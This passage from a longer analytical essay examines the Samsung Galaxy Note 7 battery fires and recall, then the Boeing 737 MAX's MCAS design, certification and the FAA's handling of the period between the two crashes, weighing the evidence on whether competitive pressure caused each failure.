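In the United States, Samsung began the exchange without involving the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, although companies are supposed to notify it of a hazard within 24 hours. Consumerist's *The Inside Story Of How Samsung Botched The Galaxy Note 7 Recall* (2016) points out that shops could therefore still legally sell the phone and passengers could take it on planes. By the official recall on 15 September, Samsung had 92 American reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones*.

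The replacement phones contained batteries from a second supplier. On 5 October the CPSC began investigating a fire on a Southwest Airlines plane in Louisville, Kentucky, which was caused by a replacement phone, according to press reports. Everyone got off unharmed. Samsung stopped production, sales and exchanges on 10 October (Samsung, 2016), and three days later the American recall grew to cover every Note 7, about 1.9 million phones.

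CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* lists 96 overheating reports, 23 of them since September, with 13 burns and 47 cases of property damage. That leaves 73 earlier reports, but the previous notice listed 92, with twice as many burns, so Samsung or the agency had apparently discarded at least 19 of them. Neither notice lists a death.

### Two suppliers, two faults

Samsung announced the results of its second investigation on 23 January 2017. It had hired three outside firms, including the engineering consultancy Exponent and the testing company UL. The slides presented by Exponent's Kevin White are the most detailed first-hand account of what went wrong inside the battery cells.

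The original batteries that failed came from Samsung SDI, an affiliate of Samsung Electronics. White (2017), in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*, reported that the pouch was too small for the roll inside it. The tight fit damaged the negative electrode in the corner nearest the negative tab. Ordinary charging could then break down the separator or deposit metallic lithium, either of which could lead to a short circuit. Samsung and Exponent found this damage in every cell they examined from this supplier. UL also found that some separators were too thin.

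Amperex Technology made the replacement batteries. Their pouches had enough room, but welding the positive tab left sharp bumps on the metal. As the cell swelled and shrank, the bumps pushed towards the negative foil opposite, and in some of the failed cells they were tall enough to reach it. Some cells also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the tab.

A few outsiders doubted that this fully explained the fires. Instrumental, a company that helps manufacturers find product faults, took a Note 7 apart and found almost no space above the battery. According to Gadget Hacks, designers usually leave about 10% for the battery to swell. Samsung's investigators had cleared the phone's electronics, and UL and Exponent were working for Samsung. But these investigators had seen the defects in the cells, and Samsung had reproduced the fires in its laboratory, whereas Instrumental had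 only inferred that the tight space was dangerous. The lack of space may still have made the problem worse. Samsung later put more room and brackets around its batteries, which would make sense under either explanation.

### Why the first diagnosis looked sound

In late August, Samsung had scans of some of the faulty phones. The Samsung SDI batteries bulged, but the other supplier's did not. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Losing the Battle of the Bulge*, that "there was no explanation for the bulges". But customers were complaining, telephone companies wanted answers, and Koh felt he knew enough to act. Samsung said publicly that the fault was "isolated to the battery cell from one supplier only".

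Exponent's first analysis of the Amperex cells supported this. White reported that it found nothing wrong with their pouch, design or manufacture, and that the welding defect appeared only in cells made later. So the diagnosis was incomplete but not wrong, unlike the engine-fire theory that led to the Comet's return to service. Samsung wrongly assumed that the next few million Amperex cells would be as good as the ones it had already seen.

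Samsung had one ambiguous warning in September, when a phone sold in China burned. The company had said phones sold there were safe because their batteries came from a different supplier, Amperex. Consumerist's *Samsung Rushed Galaxy Note 7 To Beat Predictable iPhone 7 To Market* (2016) cited a Reuters report that external heat had damaged the phone. That may well be true, since early Amperex cells seem to have been sound.

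To replace the recalled phones, Samsung increased its order from Amperex to about 10 million batteries, according to Digital Trends' *Samsung explains (at last) why Galaxy Note 7 phones kept exploding*. A factory raising its output quickly may lose control of a delicate step such as welding, so someone needed to inspect the new cells as if they were a new product. Samsung's quality process had included neither X-rays nor battery disassembly. According to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*, an X-ray could have revealed the cramped electrode, but finding the bad welds required taking a battery apart.

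Consumerist reported that Samsung began X-raying batteries in South Korea after the first recall. X-raying was a reasonable way to look for the fault Samsung knew about, but not for the one Amperex was introducing.

Using the replacement phones for a while would have been a poor test of their safety. Samsung had sold about a million Note 7s in the United States by mid-September, so 92 reports of overheating meant roughly one overheated battery for every 11,000 phones. If the replacements had been equally dangerous, running 1,000 of them for a few weeks would have had about a 9% chance of producing at least one failure. A 95% chance would have required about 33,000 phones. Opening cells is much more efficient when the defect is common, because engineers can see the damage without waiting for a fire. However, White's slides don't give the proportion of Amperex cells with bad welds, so it is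 unclear how many Samsung would have had to open.

### Was the phone rushed to beat the iPhone?

Samsung introduced the Note earlier two years in a row. It moved the 2015 model's introduction from September to August, a few weeks before Apple's new phones, and unveiled the Note 7 on 3 August 2016, ten days earlier in the year than its predecessor.

The evidence for Samsung's motive is weaker. Lee and Lee's unnamed sources said that managers had heard the next iPhone would be dull, saw an opportunity, and decided to launch the Note 7 sooner. The sources also said that suppliers were under unusual pressure and that Samsung employees slept at the office. Samsung declined to say whether its view of the iPhone had affected the launch date, and said that it released products only when they were ready.

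Outsiders quoted by name said similar things, but they were guessing. In Toh (2016), *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple*, a report written with Reuters, the business professor Chang Sea-Jin said that Samsung "might have over-exerted itself". An industry analyst thought it possible that the company had not tested every way of charging the phone. The most useful remark comes from an unnamed Samsung executive, who told Reuters that "everything is on a very tight schedule". The executive said this before the recall was announced, so it was not a judgment made in hindsight.

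None of these sources identifies a battery test that Samsung dropped or shortened to meet the August date. An executive at one telephone company, also unnamed, told Lee and Lee that his team began testing the phone in May and had the usual amount of time. The team was checking antennas and data speeds, and found nothing wrong with the battery. The absence of X-rays and disassembly looks like a gap in Samsung's normal process that would have existed even without a new iPhone.

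Competition may have mattered more through its effect on the phone's design than on its launch date. Phone makers were trying to fit longer-lasting batteries into thin phones, and some experts cited in Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017) thought this had contributed to the fires. This could plausibly explain why the battery pouch was overfilled. Samsung would have faced the same design pressure with an October launch, though it might have had more time to notice the defect.

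### The rush to replace it

The claim that Samsung hurried the replacements is much better supported, because its own executives admitted it. Koh said in January that the company had wanted to change the batteries quickly out of concern for its customers. He apologized for "not having vetted the B batteries thoroughly", according to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires*. Justin Denison, an executive at Samsung's American arm, told CNET that the supplier had introduced the defect in the rush to make enough batteries, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Samsung Answers Burning Note 7 Questions, Vows Better Batteries*.

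Both men were speaking after the event. Denison put much of the blame on Amperex, and Koh gave a flattering reason for Samsung's haste. But Koh's admission of poor checks made Samsung look bad, so that part of his statement is fairly credible.

The effect of competition from Apple on this second rush is harder to establish. The iPhone 7 went on sale on 16 September, while Samsung was trying to get its own phone back into shops. Customers who took refunds could have bought an iPhone, so Samsung had a commercial reason to prefer exchanges. But no named witness or published company document gives this as the reason for the rush, and millions of owners with dangerous phones would have put Samsung under pressure even without a rival.

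Samsung had good reason to issue the first recall quickly. The Samsung SDI cells were dangerous, and waiting for a complete explanation would have left people using them. Samsung could tell owners to stop using their phones without a full diagnosis, but it needed good evidence that the replacement Note 7s were safe before handing them out. If it had offered only refunds or other models until it had inspected the new cells, it would have prevented the fires in replacement phones. Opening a reasonable sample of the new cells would probably have prevented those fires too, unless the bad welds were rare.

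The Wall Street Journal suggested that regulators might have learned more about the cause if Samsung had not bypassed the CPSC. Involving them sooner would have made the instructions clearer, but it probably wouldn't have exposed the second fault. One remedy in the CPSC's own September recall was a new Note 7 with a different battery. *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (Kaye, 2017) acknowledges that the agency had far fewer resources than Samsung, which it says assigned more people to this one problem than the whole agency employed.

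### Two weeks, then fifteen

Samsung announced the first recall less than two weeks after the first fires. After it stopped production in October, it investigated again for 15 weeks. About 700 engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries in a purpose-built facility that charged and discharged them automatically. They varied the voltage, turned fast charging on and off, removed back covers to see whether waterproofing trapped heat, and tested the iris scanner. Samsung could hardly have done all this before warning its customers, but inspecting the replacement cells would have taken only a small part of that effort.

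In September 2016, Lee and Lee reported that the first recall might cost as much as $2 billion. By the time Samsung announced its findings, customers had returned more than 96% of the three million phones sold. Jin and Lee (2017) put the damage to operating profit at $5.3 billion in *Samsung says batteries caused Note 7 fires, may delay new phone launch*.

Samsung then introduced eight battery checks, including X-rays, disassembly, and repeated charging and discharging. It also appointed outside battery experts as advisers and promised to share its methods with standards bodies. NanaimoNewsNOW's *Samsung details causes of Note 7 fires but questions remain* reported that Samsung was delaying its next major phone, the Galaxy S8, which it would normally have announced in February.

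The industry's voluntary standard for phone batteries dated from 2006 and hadn't been revised since 2011, according to IndustryWeek's *Samsung Note 7 Battery Fires Reveal Flawed Safeguards, US Says*. The CPSC began reviewing it with Samsung, battery makers and the wireless industry. CPSC's *High Energy Density Batteries Status Report* (2018) says the Note 7 recall and a recall of self-balancing scooters the same year made battery safety a priority for the agency.

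## How the Boeing 737 MAX was designed and certified, 2011–2017

There is better evidence that Airbus influenced Boeing than that Samsung hurried its phone to beat Apple. The claim about Samsung depends mostly on unnamed employees, whereas Boeing changed its plans in public. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business doubted that putting new engines on the 737 made commercial sense. By the end of August, he was promoting the aircraft that became the 737 MAX.

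Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, false readings from a single sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. The most detailed account of how Boeing developed that software is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it as an indictment of Boeing and the FAA, but they had about 600,000 pages of records, and they quote internal emails at length and include some of Boeing's replies.

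### An order from American Airlines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that Airbus would find the job harder than it expected. He didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737, because it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case". He expected Boeing to build a new small airliner instead, perhaps towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering a replacement for the 737 since 2005.

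That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, according to a New York Times account that the committee's staff accepted. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but he told McNerney it was about to order hundreds from Airbus, and that Boeing would have to offer something similar soon or lose the business. On 20 July American announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also agreed to buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines, although Boeing had not yet formally approved that version. Boeing launched the MAX on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

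The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that fitting new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. A new design would have taken longer, and Airbus was already collecting orders. Boeing was also reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 it built.

The 737 was an awkward aircraft to update, though updating an old aircraft was not reckless in itself. Airbus had done the same, and Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by the time the FAA certified it in March 2017.

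### Why the new engines needed software

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so it sat close to the ground. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

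This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too great, the wing stalls and loses lift. In the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle could pitch the nose up further. The aircraft also had trouble with a manoeuvre the FAA requires in certification, a high-speed turn at a high angle of attack. As pilots pulled back on the control column, the resistance slackened, although the rules require a smooth response.

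Boeing's engineers first considered fixing small metal vanes to the wings, but this did not solve the problem. They then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. The MAX had one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight and switched to the other for the next.
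2. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, the flight control computer activated MCAS. The pilot did not have to do anything.
3. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down.
4. If the reading was still too high afterwards, MCAS could activate again.

MCAS would normally stop once lowering the nose had reduced the sensor's reading. If the sensor was stuck at a high value, the reading stayed high and the software could keep tilting the tail. Pilots could tilt the tail back with their trim controls, or use two switches to cut off the electrical power that moved it. Pulling on the column alone was not enough for long. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after MCAS had activated twice without the pilot correcting it.

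Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Tail movement | Once per activation, with limited power | Repeated, up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the column | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

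The tanker's design shows that Boeing knew how to limit MCAS, but not that anyone considered the same limits for the MAX and rejected them.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing at first intended MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots would hardly ever meet, and to tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly close to a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a version of MCAS that worked at those speeds and could tilt the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

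The change made a false reading much more dangerous, and MCAS still depended on a single sensor. But Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the new version he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He was responsible for the MAX's design, but no engineers reported directly to him, and he said he had relied on the engineers' advice.

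A few hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Forkner deceived anyone, because the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether he knew about the redesign himself.

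Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had seen the new version on test flights. The committee's staff accepted that some of Boeing's messages had mentioned it. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or some of its safety documents. So some FAA staff may have seen the new MCAS in flight while others, who had to judge its safety or approve the manual, worked from an outdated description.

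### No simulator required

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots need to fly the new version. There are five levels of training, from A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, with at most 16 hours of training on a computer. Teal called this a "design objective".

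Boeing had a direct commercial reason to avoid simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to almost $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken at least 7 or 8% of its profit on Southwest's aircraft. Boeing could have afforded that, but it may have worried more about other sales. Airlines that already flew 737s would have to retrain their pilots if they switched to Airbus, and a simulator requirement would have reduced the MAX's advantage. Some airlines also lacked access to simulators.

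In May 2013 Teal listed pilot training among the programme's open risks, partly because MCAS required a change to the autopilot. That month a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. One of their records included a complaint that "every new buzzword" would cost Boeing and the airlines money because manuals and training would have to change. According to an email summarizing the discussion, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to use the name MCAS inside Boeing but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabilizer.

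No senior managers attended. Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to regulators and customers and called it "new". The committee's staff conceded that Boeing had not hidden the system from the FAA and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, but objected that describing it that way had kept the FAA from looking closely. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) supported them in its timeline of the certification. In a passage quoted in the House report, the office found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it in detail.

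The training aim also affected the equipment on board. In 2013 an engineer asked for synthetic airspeed, a computer-calculated speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers refused because of the cost and because the FAA might then require simulator training. Boeing also dropped a planned warning light for MCAS and used the existing Speed Trim light instead. The planned light would have come on only if MCAS failed to activate, so it could not have warned pilots of a false activation, but pilots would have learned from it that MCAS existed.

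Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX, two years before the FAA decided. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed to Level B training, a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours. When colleagues raised the possibility of simulator training in March 2017, the chief technical pilot wrote, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later persuaded one foreign airline not to use a simulator, and boasted of saving the company "a sick amount" of money.

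Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, testified that the company had left MCAS out of the manuals to avoid burdening pilots with information they didn't need. That is a reasonable principle for a manual, and some at Boeing may have believed it applied here. But the record from 2013, written before there were any crashes to explain, gives a different reason.

### What the engineers asked

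On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about simulator tests in which the stabilizer moved without a pilot's command. One pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with the problem in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance allows. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutoff switches and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

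The engineer asked how Boeing should classify the failure, suggesting that it could be "hazardous" if pilots who had been taught about MCAS would react quickly enough, but should be "catastrophic" if some would not. Boeing chose "hazardous". FAA guidance holds that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so the higher rating would have made it hard to justify using one sensor. The engineer had suggested the lower rating assuming that pilots would know about MCAS, but Boeing later removed it from their manuals.

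Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The wording stayed almost the same even after Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Boeing found no record of giving any of the documents to the FAA and said it wasn't required to.

Only one pilot was slow to respond, which is a small sample, but the simulator tests were also easier than a real emergency. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor could make the pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall and produce false airspeed and altitude readings at the same time. The NTSB later found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of this together. Boeing had assumed they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the usual procedure.

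In December 2015 another engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, or whether the software checked the reading. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

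Engineers and pilots met on 22 June 2016 to settle these questions. They decided that Boeing didn't need to redesign MCAS to deal with false readings, because other systems would also react to the fault and MCAS would have a small effect by comparison. They considered their other changes too minor to need more flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that this was the collective judgment of experts, who thought pilots could handle the problem with familiar techniques.

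The committee's staff picked these emails out of an enormous archive after the two crashes, and some of the engineers were asking questions rather than objecting to the design. But several people had independently identified the two weaknesses that mattered. Checking whether MCAS shut down after a false reading would also have taken little work, and it didn't require predicting how a frightened crew would behave.

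### The warning that did not work

Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software wrongly linked the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the aircraft lacked a working alert. Boeing blamed its supplier, but Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, but decided not to fix it until 2020, when it planned to introduce a larger version of the aircraft. Staff drafted a notice to the airlines but never sent it, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. By October 2018, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert.

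The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, although Boeing had to supply it once it was part of the approved design. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped a crew or mechanic identify a bad sensor, which would have been especially useful on an aircraft where one bad sensor could set off MCAS. The original mistake does not appear to be connected to competition with Airbus, and Boeing timed the repair to suit the launch of its next model.

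### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do this work. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. By November 2016 the FAA had handed over 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA originally kept the authority to approve the main safety analysis of the stabilizer. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval. In January 2017 it rejected the safety analysis of the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, and at the same time gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

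An authorized Boeing employee had also agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four authorized employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee's staff found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. This kind of pressure can arise without competition, since a company with no rivals would still want its aircraft certified quickly.

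The FAA's offices shared information poorly, and each group knew only part of what MCAS did. FAA staff wrote 88 special papers on features of the MAX, but none about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that the FAA would probably have required one if its engineers had fully understood the system. It thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column. The FAA also exempted the MAX from having a display that ranks warnings by urgency, after Boeing argued that fitting one was impractical and too expensive. Every other current Boeing airliner had one.

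Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the committee and its aviation subcommittee, were less critical. In a June 2020 statement published by AJOT, they responded to the Inspector General's timeline, saying that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to reconsider. Their statement came three months before the House report.

A later review by the Inspector General, which HSToday summarizes, supports parts of both accounts. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had contributed to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that the delegation system didn't ensure that Boeing's authorized employees were independent enough. Compliance with the process is therefore weak evidence that the MAX was safe, but it counts against the idea that the FAA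 waived its normal process to help Boeing catch up with Airbus.

### The countdown clock and the factory

The programme's managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first time workers powered up a MAX in the factory and to the plane's first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and said it reminded people of the schedule and "the value of a day". After the first flight, in January 2016, Boeing gave Teal company stock to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

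The schedule alone is weak evidence of harm, but a 2012 presentation about costs is more relevant. It shows that Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks whether a change to the electronics has broken something that worked before. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in its engineering simulator. The House report does not link any of these hours to a test that would have exposed MCAS.

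The best-known complaint about production pressure came after certification. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that the schedule was damaging quality and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that when they met in July, he told the programme head that the military would have stopped production over such problems. He recalled the reply as "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

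Pierson wrote his warning before either crash, but it was about poor workmanship, and MCAS would have been dangerous even on a perfectly built aircraft. The sensor that failed on the Indonesian flight was a refurbished replacement that a mechanic had fitted the day before, not the one Boeing had installed.

### What Airbus explains

Airbus is the clearest example so far of a rival changing an engineering project. Without the A320neo and American's order, Boeing would probably have kept its plan for a new aircraft instead of fitting large engines to a 1960s design that sat low to the ground. Competition also helps explain the training aim, which Boeing wrote into its contract with Southwest four months after launching the MAX.

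Competition with Airbus explains much less well why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The aircraft already had two, and Boeing later planned to connect both to MCAS by changing the software. Comparing their readings might have required another cockpit warning and more training, but the committee's staff quoted no document in which Boeing rejected a second sensor for that reason or to save time. The broken alert and the wrong answer about MCAS shutting down look like ordinary mistakes. Some former employees say Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas led it to put profit before engineering, but that claim is more about the company's culture than about competition with Airbus.

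The most important steps Boeing missed were a new failure analysis after the 2016 redesign and a proper answer to the engineers' questions. Only circumstantial evidence links these omissions to the race with Airbus. Participants in the June 2016 meeting decided against more flight tests because they considered the changes minor, and the meeting notes do not mention the schedule. With certification nine months away, Boeing had an obvious reason to welcome that conclusion, but the engineers may have sincerely believed it. There is much stronger evidence that Boeing played down MCAS to avoid extra certification work and training, because employees wrote down that reason at the time.

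Making MCAS compare both sensors would very probably have prevented the two crashes, since each began with false readings from a single sensor. A new failure analysis would have helped only if Boeing had also questioned its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Simulator training might not have helped if it had left out this failure. But pilots who recognized the problem could survive it. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, MCAS also pushed the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutoff switches, and they landed safely.

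## The five months between the two 737 MAX crashes

The next morning, 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

When the Comets returned to service in 1954, nobody knew what had destroyed the first one. Within about a week of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had a much better idea of what had gone wrong. They decided that the MAX could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because they believed pilots could deal with the fault if it happened again. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready.

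### The directive that didn't name MCAS

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft trim itself nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the trimming could start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. Boeing told pilots to follow the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, which included using the two cutoff switches. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to put similar instructions in their flight manuals.

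This was the interim measure, and neither document named MCAS. An FAA draft had included the name, but a manager told the agency's engineers to remove it. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. He thought it was more important for them to recognize a runaway stabilizer than to troubleshoot MCAS.

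Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who represented a society of human-factors specialists, disagreed. She said pilots needed to understand what MCAS did, and that its failure did not look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The directive gave them a long list of possible signs that didn't clearly point to MCAS, and it required no training.

Airlines asked Boeing for more information, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a message that named and described MCAS. Most MAX pilots and airlines had never heard of the system.

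On 27 November Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines' pilots, and someone recorded the meeting. One Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software". Another argued that MCAS was not a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system and could step in. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known MCAS was on the aircraft. The Boeing officials said their planned changes, including one to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, would take "maybe six weeks-ish". They did not mention the test pilot who had taken more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator, though they may not have known about him.

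### What the FAA found out that winter

On 17 December Boeing briefed the FAA on how it had developed MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that it had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful, and that its hazard assessment still described the earlier version. It maintained that this broke no rules.

FAA engineers began a detailed review in January. According to the inspector general's timeline, as reported by Insurance Journal, this gave some of them their first full explanation of how MCAS worked. Their draft report, dated 8 February, found no violation by Boeing. But *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reported that the draft also concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers still had the draft when the second MAX crashed, and they never finished it because they considered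 it "overtaken by events".

Meanwhile, Boeing was still resisting extra training. On 30 January it proposed that pilots moving to the MAX learn about MCAS through Level A training, which only requires reading. It said its original reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that the new software would qualify for Level A. It scheduled simulator tests for 13 March.

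Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two senior congressmen on 14 February. He and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

### The Ethiopian crash and the grounding

On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false reading from one sensor had again triggered MCAS.

This crew did use the cutoff switches, but they had not reduced thrust after takeoff, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a staff memo based on the preliminary accident report, explains that at such speeds the force on the tail can make it almost impossible to trim the aircraft by hand. The pilots turned the electrical system back on, and the nose went down again. Slowing down might have saved them, but they had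 followed the directive's main instruction, so the crash was strong evidence that the interim measure was too weak.

By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

Some FAA engineers disagreed. According to Airlinerwatch's (2023) summary of an inspector general's report, they suggested a grounding because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's limit, but it was incomplete and managers had not reviewed it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says the agency was waiting for better data and did not override an internal recommendation. Both accounts could be true if the engineers raised the idea without formally recommending it.

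On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called Bahrami and showed him that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, a condition for MCAS to activate. Bahrami told the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the grounding at three that afternoon.

### Fifteen crashes in thirty years

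On 3 December 2018, FAA staff completed an estimate of how dangerous the MAX was. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's standard way of predicting how much harm a fault in an airliner will cause.

FAA analysts assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake. They estimated that, even with the agency's directive in force, a future fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years if nobody fixed the software, or roughly one every two years. Those crashes would kill over 2,900 people.

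The MAX kept flying despite the high risk in the analysis. The fleet was still small, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The analysis went to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. According to a Boeing statement in The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes*, the board decided that the directive and the bulletin "sufficed" until the software was ready.

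A rough calculation shows why the risk could look acceptable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would spend 144,000 aircraft-years in service, so fifteen crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft in March 2019, so at that rate it would have one MCAS crash about every 25 years. The chance of a crash in the eight months between the analysis and the end of July would be about 3%. A real fleet grows gradually and so spends less time in service than this assumes, which means the risk per aircraft could easily be twice as high.

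Even 3% is a lot for an airliner. American airlines had lost one passenger in the previous decade, in more than 90 million flights.

The expected number of crashes also depends heavily on the assumption about how many pilots fail. If ten times as many fail, ten times as many crashes are expected. The table below varies only this assumption.

| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in eight months with 387 aircraft |
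|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 74% |

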